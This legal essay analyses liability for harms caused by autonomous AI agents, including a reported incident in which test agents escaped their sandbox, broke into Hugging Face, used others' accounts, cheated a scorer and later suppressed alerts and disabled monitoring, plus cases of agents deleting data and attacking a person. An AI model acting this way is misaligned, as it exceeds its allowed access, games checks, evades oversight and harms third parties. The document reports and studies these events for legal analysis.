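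In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy legally protected material. Its log includes a warning that infringement is likely and a note that it is going ahead because its objective takes priority. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as knowing about that warning. They compare AI to what criminal law calls an innocent agent, such as a small child whom an adult sends to steal. The law treats the adult as the thief, much as Holmes treated the owner of a spring gun as the person who fired it.

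This method suits a system with a built-in harmful aim, which is the same kind of evidence as the height of Briney's barrel. It is less useful for an agent built on a general-purpose language model, because the developer may never have specified the harmful aim and the deployer usually had no part in training the model. Clark's robot may have had the aim of clearing the doorway, but that does not show that Clark wanted it to ram anyone. An unread warning in a log is evidence at most of what somebody should have known, which again points to negligence. Mukherjee and Chang partly concede this. They would find no fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behaviour and poor safeguards did not enable it, and they accept that new kinds of behaviour may be hard to trace to any design choice.

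Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, such as a tort claim, and attribute it to the people behind the agent. They liken this to an employer's liability for an employee's torts. A court would consider how far the agent chose its own methods, whether it persisted in its goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and whether it worked in a high-risk field such as finance or healthcare.

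This could apply to Clark, because his robot chose to ram the sleeper in pursuit of its goal. One objection is that treating an agent's acts as intentional effectively makes it a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that the agent would gain no rights and owe no damages, and that a finding of intent in a tort claim would not carry over to criminal law. That is a good answer, but their reliance on unexplained behaviour is harder to defend. If nobody can explain why the robot rammed the sleeper, a court might reasonably make the victim's claim easier to prove, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence that anyone intended the injury.

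A court also needs someone to whom it can attribute the conduct. Gervais and Nay assume that every AI system has an identifiable person behind it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who also rejects legal personhood for AI but points out that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a responsible position. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was anonymous, so even if a court had been willing to call the attack intentional, Shambaugh would still have needed to find out whom to sue.

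## The Hugging Face intrusion and the defence that the AI acted on its own

Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems in July 2026 and, like Shambaugh, did not know whose agent it was dealing with. OpenAI identified itself as the deployer on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Two lawsuits followed in California, where a statute in force since January 2026 limits how far OpenAI can blame the agents.

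### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents without the full safeguards of its public products, to measure everything they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion were among those 198.

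The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and looked for answers there. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 21 July that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing some.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. In a later timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute, and estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit, puts the number of agents in the hundreds.

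OpenAI added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also used other people's accounts on four more online services.

OpenAI says no human directed any of this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Other agents declined to take part. The break-in was also pointless. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They had read a public version of the scoring software that also checked how an answer was found, but OpenAI was using a version without that check.

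### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. When it told the public on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI and the state give contradictory accounts of how OpenAI found out about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts prompted an investigation on 19 July, that the investigation linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and that OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference affects how good OpenAI's monitoring looks. It matters less to whether the agents were unattended, because in both versions nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack until days after the last action in Hugging Face's timeline.

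There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, as well as internet access that the company had not allowed. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the problems they found and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communications meant.

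American courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer, so a company cannot always avoid liability by saying that the employee responsible did not know. Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can combine what different employees knew. That may matter here, because one team had seen the agents' behaviour in May and another dealt with its effects in July.

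OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged bad behaviour, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It would then have had two and a half more days to stop the attack, whereas the founder of PocketOS had nine seconds. So in this case the deployer was absent because it had not arranged to monitor the tests.

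The company making these admissions has a strong interest in how people see the incident, but the security firm CrowdStrike helped it check the facts, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. The state's allegations need more caution because its complaint makes them "based on information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not seen at first hand and still has to prove.

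### What section 1714.46 bars

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code now bars an obvious defence for OpenAI, that its agents did this on their own. The state Assembly passed the bill 70 to 1 in May 2025, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, and the law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers developers, businesses that adapt someone else's model, and deployers. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. A language model connected to tools easily fits this definition, but a spring gun doesn't because it makes no inferences.

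Such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". But under the next subsection, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may offer evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

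Clark, the shopkeeper whose robot broke a sleeper's arm, shows how similar a barred defence and a permitted one can be. In California he could not defend himself by saying that he only told the robot to keep the doorway clear and that it chose to ram someone. He could say that it had behaved perfectly in months of testing and that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected a ramming. Both defences start from the fact that Clark did not choose the ramming. But the permitted one depends on what a person could have known, so the victim can answer it with evidence about the tests, whereas the barred one would defeat the victim's claim however careless Clark had been.

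The section probably has a similar effect on causation. A careless person can sometimes escape liability because someone else's free and deliberate act came between the carelessness and the harm. Clark cannot argue that his robot was that someone else, but he can still try to prove that the robot did not break the arm, or that a vandal had reprogrammed it that afternoon.

Sharing the blame works in much the same way. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face had left itself open to attack and note that it fixed the weakness afterwards. A jury might then reduce the damages. But OpenAI could not ask the jury to assign 30% of the fault to the model, because a model is neither a person nor, on any ordinary reading, an entity.

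Baker Botts fairly describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". Like the present-owner rule, it removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove the claim. That claim will usually be for negligence, under an older section of the Civil Code that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill.

The wording has a gap that could matter here, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in either California suit. The state can reply that it sues for the people of California and that the danger is to them. An advocacy group suing over an intrusion into someone else's systems has a weaker reply. Even so, OpenAI would gain little from the gap, because the agents are not legal persons and a court has no other reason to treat them as independent wrongdoers.

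### Whether OpenAI knew it was breaking in

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an American advocacy group, sued OpenAI over the intrusion under computer-crime law. Such laws generally require knowledge or intent. California's, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to someone who knowingly and without permission accesses another person's computer system. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. Both also allow civil claims for losses that a violation causes.

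The easier question is whether OpenAI's agents had permission, and they did not. An OpenAI engineer frustrated by the 198 unsolved tasks would have had no right to break into Hugging Face and copy the answers. The broadcaster KQED observed that Hugging Face's production database is no more on the public internet than a bank's vault is on the pavement. A device may do only what its owner may do in person, so OpenAI's absence did not give its agents permission to break in.

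But the engineer would have known whose server he was in, whereas OpenAI says nobody at the company knew until 20 July that its agents had been inside Hugging Face.

The plaintiffs could try to get round this by pointing out that OpenAI told its agents to exploit software and ran them with fewer of the refusals that might have held them back. But the targets OpenAI gave them were inside the test. It did not tell them to attack anything outside it, though it may have been careless about containing them.

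The signs before the attack are better evidence. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" indications that its agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI was at most negligent, but if they saw that agents were misusing outsiders' systems and let the tests go on, it was at least reckless. If they saw this happen often enough, its position begins to resemble that of Baker, who had read the records of her robot ramming people. OpenAI's account of late May falls somewhere between ignoring and missing the signs, because a team did see disallowed internet access, but that is much less than seeing a break-in at a named company.

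The plaintiffs could also ask the court to treat the agents' records as the company's knowledge, since one agent wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised. The proposals by Mukherjee and Chang and by Gervais and Nay would support this, but a judge applying a statute that also carries criminal penalties has good reason to be cautious about them. No employee appears to have read the agent's reasoning during the attack.

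On the published evidence, recklessness is arguable but knowledge is doubtful, so a claim under computer-crime law looks hard to win. The statutes also limit who may sue. Section 502 gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and the federal Act gives one to a person who suffered damage or loss. Hugging Face would qualify under either, but it has been working with OpenAI since the incident, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. An advocacy group would have to show a loss of its own.

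### A public nuisance

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Other states had already put pressure on the company. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information.

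Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a safe road or clean air. In California, the interference must be substantial and affect a community or a considerable number of people. Officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance, a remedy called abatement, even if nobody has been injured yet.

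Prosecutors used the same idea against the blacksmith in *State v. Moore*, and failed because nobody had shown that his shot could do any harm on the road. Bonta can at least show that OpenAI's agents reached systems outside the company. His complaint alleges that they entered or attacked systems besides Hugging Face's, and that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents in the complaint involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

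The figure of 80 does not show how many of the incidents reached anyone outside OpenAI, or how much harm they did. OpenAI said on 28 July, early in its review, that it had found nothing else as severe as the intrusion into Hugging Face. The state in effect blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, alleging that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

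The state also has to connect these incidents with a danger to the general public. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. This is a prediction, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in at an AI company is weak evidence that agents will attack a hospital. But agents that attack whatever system seems likely to hold an answer could attack a hospital's systems too.

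American judges disagree about how far public nuisance should extend beyond its origins in land and highways. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 an appeal court there upheld much of an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. In one respect, OpenAI's case is closer to the old nuisances than either of these, because the state is complaining about something dangerous that escaped while OpenAI was using it, not about a product that customers took home.

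The paint case suggests that knowledge will matter here too, but the knowledge required is easier to prove than under a computer-crime statute. The state can try to show that OpenAI knew its testing was dangerous, without showing that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

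OpenAI's best answer may be that little remains to abate. After the intrusion it paused some of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its more capable models use tools. Bonta disputes that the danger has passed. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

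### A claim about OpenAI's own words

The state's other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to hold the models. It says OpenAI instead left out safeguards on purpose, broke its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its defences were too weak.

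The agents' independence is no defence to this claim, whether or not section 1714.46 applies, because a false promise about safeguards is false even if no harm results. The state would have to prove what OpenAI promised, that the promises were likely to mislead people, and that the testing did not match them. OpenAI has already conceded part of the last point by saying that it did not extend its strongest safeguards to every internal test. It could still win if its public statements were about the models it sells, or if they were vaguer than the state claims.

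Stanciuc reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Barmann also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, none of which would compensate Hugging Face.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000, which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. If it counted a million people who saw misleading assurances, the total would be $2.5 billion.

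At his press conference, Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is close to the negligence standard, but the complaint alleges public nuisance and unfair competition instead. A negligence claim would require a victim who suffered a loss, and the victim with the clearest claim has not joined the suit.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. This response may work as public relations but could backfire in court, because a company that says the whole industry knew about a problem will find it harder to argue that the problem came as a surprise. Pusateri did not use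 the defence that the AI acted on its own, although OpenAI's description of "dangerous actions that no human directed" comes close to it. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on liability by early December 2026.

### Anthropic's tests and the wider industry

Pusateri had a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic has disclosed that its models entered three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic both developed and deployed those models, so if one of the organisations sued it in California, section 1714.46 would also bar it from arguing that the AI acted on its own. The organisation would still have to prove that Anthropic wronged it and that it suffered a loss. A model that looked around a server and left may have caused little loss beyond the cost of checking what it did.

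Four advocacy organisations have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false report and that another bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs argue that no developer can reliably control its systems, so a court must stop them.

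A judge would have to go much further to accept that argument than to accept Bonta's. It relies heavily on executives' own warnings about catastrophe, and a warning that a technology may one day be disastrous doesn't prove that a particular business practice is unlawful now. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property themselves, a requirement the attorney general doesn't have to meet.

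In Europe, a regulator may act against the companies before a court does. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had questioned both companies about how they test and contain their models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

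Such a fine does not depend on duty, causation or injury, so the autonomy defence is barely relevant. The dispute will be over whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from acting on the incidents. OpenAI says the model behind most of the intrusion was for internal research and was never meant for release, which supports their view. But agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, also took part. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind.

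Kovacs reported Anthropic's statement that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled. Companies disclose such risks so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned, and the statement concedes nothing about any particular claim. In California, the question is narrower than it was because a defendant can no longer win by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The open questions are how much the AI's makers and users should have foreseen, and who can afford to pay if they lose. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes a filing for Anthropic's share offering, dated 10 November 2026, which warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

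## Foreseeability and reasonable care when nobody is watching

The owner of a spring gun knew what it would do, but an AI agent may hurt somebody in a way that surprises its deployer, its developer and the victim. A deployer who is no longer allowed to blame the agent can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The victim can defeat that argument by showing that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, even if nobody could have predicted the exact course of events.

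### Oil on the water

The leading case is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The Privy Council, in London, then heard final appeals from much of the Commonwealth. In October 1951 the ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a timber wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries and restarted it because he believed the oil would not burn in the open. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell onto cotton waste floating on debris. The waste set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

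The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under a 1921 English decision, they would still have had to pay, because the fire was a direct result of their carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule because it thought it unjust to hold someone liable for any disaster that followed from a trivial slip. It held that the damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable, but that did not make the operators liable for the fire.

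The owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought their own case and won in 1966. They produced different evidence, which showed that the ship's chief engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The operators had no good reason to take that risk. Foreseeability therefore depends partly on what someone in the defendant's job ought to know. For a deployer, that includes test results and reports of what similar agents have done.

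### The lamp in the manhole

The House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows how surprising an accident can be and still count as foreseeable. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea for about a quarter of an hour, leaving an open manhole inside a canvas tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the hole. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it in. Paraffin vapour exploded, flames rose 30 feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

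The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because experts thought the explosion too unlikely for anyone to have expected it. The House of Lords disagreed, reasoning that a child who played with a paraffin lamp might well break it and burn himself, and that an explosion was just an unusual way for that to happen. It made no difference that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

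An AI agent with access to a live database fits that description well. Its deployer may not know why it would delete the records, but knows that it can. Like an absent deployer, the workmen left something dangerous unattended when one of them could have stayed.

Lord Reid accepted that a defendant might escape liability if some new and unexpected factor had caused the accident. A deployer might have that excuse if a criminal broke in and altered the agent's commands, but probably not if the deployer had left the entry point unsecured.

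### How to describe the harm

The two cases apply the same test, and the results depend on how the judges described the harm. The wharf's owners might have won if the question had been whether spilled oil could damage a wharf, and the boy would have lost if it had been whether a lamp could explode. Judges have no formula for choosing the description. In the English case *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, which soon erupted over a worker. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, which is hard to reconcile with the lamp decision.

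The same choice arises with incidents involving AI agents:

| Incident | Narrow description | Kind of harm | Very broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | A coding agent responds to a login mismatch by wiping a storage volume | An agent with the power to delete data deletes the wrong data | Software does damage |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents infer that another company holds the answers to a test and break in | Agents told to exploit software attack a system outside the test | An experiment goes wrong |
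| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code | An agent that can publish posts something harmful about a real person | The internet upsets someone |

A narrow description of the foreseeable harm would excuse almost every deployer, because an agent chooses its own steps and may never repeat them. Everyone knows that software goes wrong, so a very broad description would excuse nobody. A description between the two is better because a deployer can act on it. Someone who knows that an agent might delete the wrong data can remove its permission to delete, without knowing what would prompt the mistake.

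American courts that follow the third Restatement choose in a more disciplined way. Section 29 limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The court asks which risk made the conduct careless, and then whether the harm resulted from that risk. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, and she drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because she might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

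The Supreme Court of Iowa, which also decided *Katko*, adopted this test in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road overnight. The couple were at home but did not notice, and the next morning a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The lower courts dismissed his claim without a trial because they thought the accident unforeseeable. The Supreme Court of Iowa reversed because a jury could find that strong winds were to be expected in September and might carry the trampoline into a driver's path.

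If it was careless to let the PocketOS agent use an unrestricted access token, that was because the agent might change or destroy something it was not supposed to touch. The deletion was that kind of harm. If the agent had instead sent a customer an insulting email, giving it the token would have been just as careless but would not have made the insult more likely, so the customer would have had to base a claim on some other fault.

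### Abungu's proposal

The Iowa judges also stopped considering foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. They now leave it to the jury, which considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless and how far liability should extend. Most American states still let judges consider foreseeability at the duty stage. In those states, a developer can try to end a case before a jury hears it by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did.

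In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that when an AI agent working with little or no oversight injures someone and the victim sues its developer, the developer should not be able to use the agent's unpredictability as a defense. Abungu's reason is that developers chose this unpredictability. They use large neural networks because these perform better than simpler, more transparent programs, and they train models to pursue a goal without specifying every step. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices".

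The proposal would change little in states such as Oregon, whose courts in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska, who presume a duty but may set it aside for policy reasons, would do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those affecting national security. The biggest change would be in states such as New York, whose judges look closely at the facts of each case. They would instead treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of an agent. Abungu would leave the rules on breach and proximate cause (the limit on how far liability extends) as they are, because juries already apply them flexibly.

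In Abungu's main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an interaction with the hospital's data that nobody could have predicted, and might win without a trial. Under the proposal, the family would reach a jury but would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was a foreseeable result.

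Abungu answers several objections:

- Unpredictability may be inherent in complex systems and not something developers chose. Abungu replies that they chose the complexity.
- Developers spend heavily on understanding their models. Abungu replies that they do this to repair a problem they created, and treat it as secondary to performance.
- Two legal scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, argue that it is unfair to make people guard against what they cannot foresee, and that doing so will not make them more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, and that the change might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.
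- Liability could discourage useful innovation. Abungu replies that the proposal covers only personal injury, and that careful developers could still win.

The reply about complexity is the weakest. Abungu's transparent alternatives, such as decision trees and rule-based systems, cannot do most of what an AI agent does, so the developer's real choice was whether to release the agent at all, and with what safeguards. That is a question about carelessness, not duty. The proposal is still sensible. A developer that releases a general-purpose agent knows that it may malfunction, and the paraffin lamp decision suggests that this knowledge is enough without any theory of abstraction.

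The proposal would not help the victims of the PocketOS deletion or the Hugging Face intrusion, who suffered no personal injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues for a broader duty, which would cover financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Under this approach, if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A break-in at another company's servers would probably qualify.

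### The unattended barge

Foreseeable harm does not by itself make a deployer careless. Every driver can foresee a crash, but the law still allows people to drive. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeal about an unattended barge.

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a New York pier, loaded with flour. Men from a tug checked its mooring ropes badly, and it drifted away with five other barges. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in its hull, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

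Judge Learned Hand wrote that the care an owner must take depends on three things: the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss it would cause (*L*) and the burden of preventing it (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand thought an owner need not always keep someone aboard, because the danger varied with the weather and the crowding of the harbour, and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But the Second Circuit held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner recovered all its losses from the collision, which a bargee could not have prevented, but only two-thirds of its losses from the sinking, because a bargee aboard could have raised the alarm.

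Supervision can therefore be worth paying for even if it cannot prevent the first mistake, especially when an incident lasts for days, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

Hand also cited an 1843 decision about a schooner that broke loose in a gale with nobody aboard. Its owners lost even though it was customary in that harbour to leave ships empty. A deployer likewise cannot win merely by showing that everyone leaves agents running overnight.

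### Posner's spring guns

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, applied similar reasoning to spring guns in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971). He wrote the article while the Brineys' appeal was pending. The jury's verdict had caused a public outcry, and Iowa's legislature had narrowly defeated a bill to allow deadly force in defence of property.

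Posner treated *Bird v Holbrook* as a conflict between two useful activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl. A spring gun might be the cheapest way to protect a garden far from its owner's house, but it endangered neighbours who came to fetch their birds. The best rule would maximise the combined value of both activities, minus the cost of injuries and protection. Posner thought that neither a complete ban nor a general permission would do this, and that courts should ask whether the owner had acted reasonably, considering the value of the property, the danger to life and limb, the chance that innocent people would wander in, any warning given, and the cost of other protection.

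The Brineys would probably have lost under this approach too, because they gave no warning and could have stored anything valuable elsewhere. But it might allow a gun behind a high wall with clear notices, which the Restatement would forbid if the gun protected only property. The Restatement's rule is better, because an owner deciding whether to set a gun is likely to overvalue his own property, while someone else bears the risk of injury. Weighing costs against risks is easier to defend for accidents, and most claims over AI agents are likely to arise from accidents.

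### A worked example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent 10,000 times a month to update customers' accounts. Each run has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing $2 million of harm to other people, so the company can expect one incident every five months. The expected harm per month is

10,000 × 1/50,000 × $2 million = $400,000.

An automatic monitor would cost $60,000 a month and prevent 70% of the harm. Having people watch every run would cost $350,000 a month and prevent 90%.

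| Precaution | Monthly cost | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm remaining | Cost plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Automatic monitor | $60,000 | $280,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| People watching | $350,000 | $360,000 | $40,000 | $390,000 |

Running the agent without the monitor would be careless, because the monitor costs $60,000 and prevents $280,000 of harm. Having people watch every run also passes the test when compared with doing nothing, though only by $10,000. But the company can buy the monitor, so human watching should be compared with that instead. Replacing the monitor with people would cost an extra $290,000 and prevent only another $80,000 of harm. Keeping the monitor and adding people would cost an extra $350,000 and prevent at most the $120,000 of harm that the monitor misses. On these figures, reasonable care does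 not require people to watch every run.

But at the same probability, replacing the monitor with people becomes worthwhile if an incident would cause more than $7.25 million of harm.

People could also watch only the dangerous runs. Suppose a tenth of the runs can delete records or move money, and these account for $320,000 of the expected harm. Watching them would cost about $35,000 a month. If the monitor alone prevented 70% of the harm from those runs, and adding people raised that to 90%, they would prevent another $64,000 of harm. Leaving those runs unwatched would therefore be careless, although leaving the rest unwatched would not.

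Even with the monitor running, the company has about a 51% chance of at least one $2 million incident in a year. If it has taken every precaution worth its cost, the victim will lose a negligence claim and need some form of strict liability to recover anything.

A victim can also lose even if the company was careless. Suppose the only precaution available costs $10,000 a month and prevents 40% of incidents. It is worth buying, since it would save $160,000. But the victim has to prove that it would probably have prevented this incident, and a 40% chance is not enough. The agent's logs may help if they show behaviour that the precaution would have caught.

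### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for AI agents. To be 95% confident that the chance of an incident is below 1 in 50,000, the company would need about 150,000 runs without an incident. That would take 15 months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Published incident data don't provide a reliable probability either. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times but doesn't state how many tests OpenAI ran, so the rate is unknown. Anthropic found that 0.8% of sampled actions appeared irreversible, but this doesn't show how many of them hurt anyone.

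An average also doesn't show whether many harms could occur at once. Ten thousand bargees are unlikely to fall asleep at the same moment, but one flaw in a model can affect every copy of it on the same day, and the deployer may then be unable to pay for the damage.

The company pays for the monitor, while strangers suffer the harm. Hand's formula gives equal weight to a dollar lost by either, and it puts a price on injuries that money cannot repair. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu uses, argues that people should prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can instead of trading it against other benefits. The Restatement's rule that owners may not shoot thieves reflects a similar view.

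Courts applying the formula usually ask how carefully the company ran its agent, and seldom whether it should have run it 10,000 times. With the monitor in place, each run costs the company $6 in monitoring and exposes strangers to $12 of expected harm. If a run earns $10 before the cost of monitoring, the company makes $4, but the total cost of $18 exceeds the benefit by $8. When an agent helps people who do not pay for it, a run can instead lose the company money even though its total benefit exceeds its total cost. Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly because it takes more account of such wider benefits.

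### What an absent deployer should do

No court has settled what reasonable care requires of someone who leaves an AI agent running. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, testing it, and having people approve its most significant actions. Such guidance does not bind a court in England or America, but a victim could cite it to show that a precaution was well known and practical.

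Limiting an agent's permissions is often the easiest precaution, and it works whatever causes the agent to go wrong. An agent doing a routine job in a test environment needs access only to that environment, so the deployer can give it a token that cannot delete the live database and that expires when the job ends. The deployer can also keep backups where the agent cannot reach them. If the agent must be able to delete things, the deployer can delay each deletion so that somebody has time to cancel it.

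**Testing** should use the same tools and permissions as the real job, in an environment that contains nothing valuable. It should include obstacles such as missing files and wrong passwords, because the PocketOS agent went wrong when it met an obstacle. A deployer should test again when the developer changes the model. Clark, the shopkeeper whose robot had behaved well for months, would have a much weaker defence if the robot's software had changed the night before. The tests also need their own safeguards, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

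Monitoring has to alert someone who can act. Failing to use a precaution one already has is hard to defend, and OpenAI did this when it ran its tests without its monitoring software. People stop reading requests for approval when they are constant, so their attention is better reserved for the few actions that could do serious harm.

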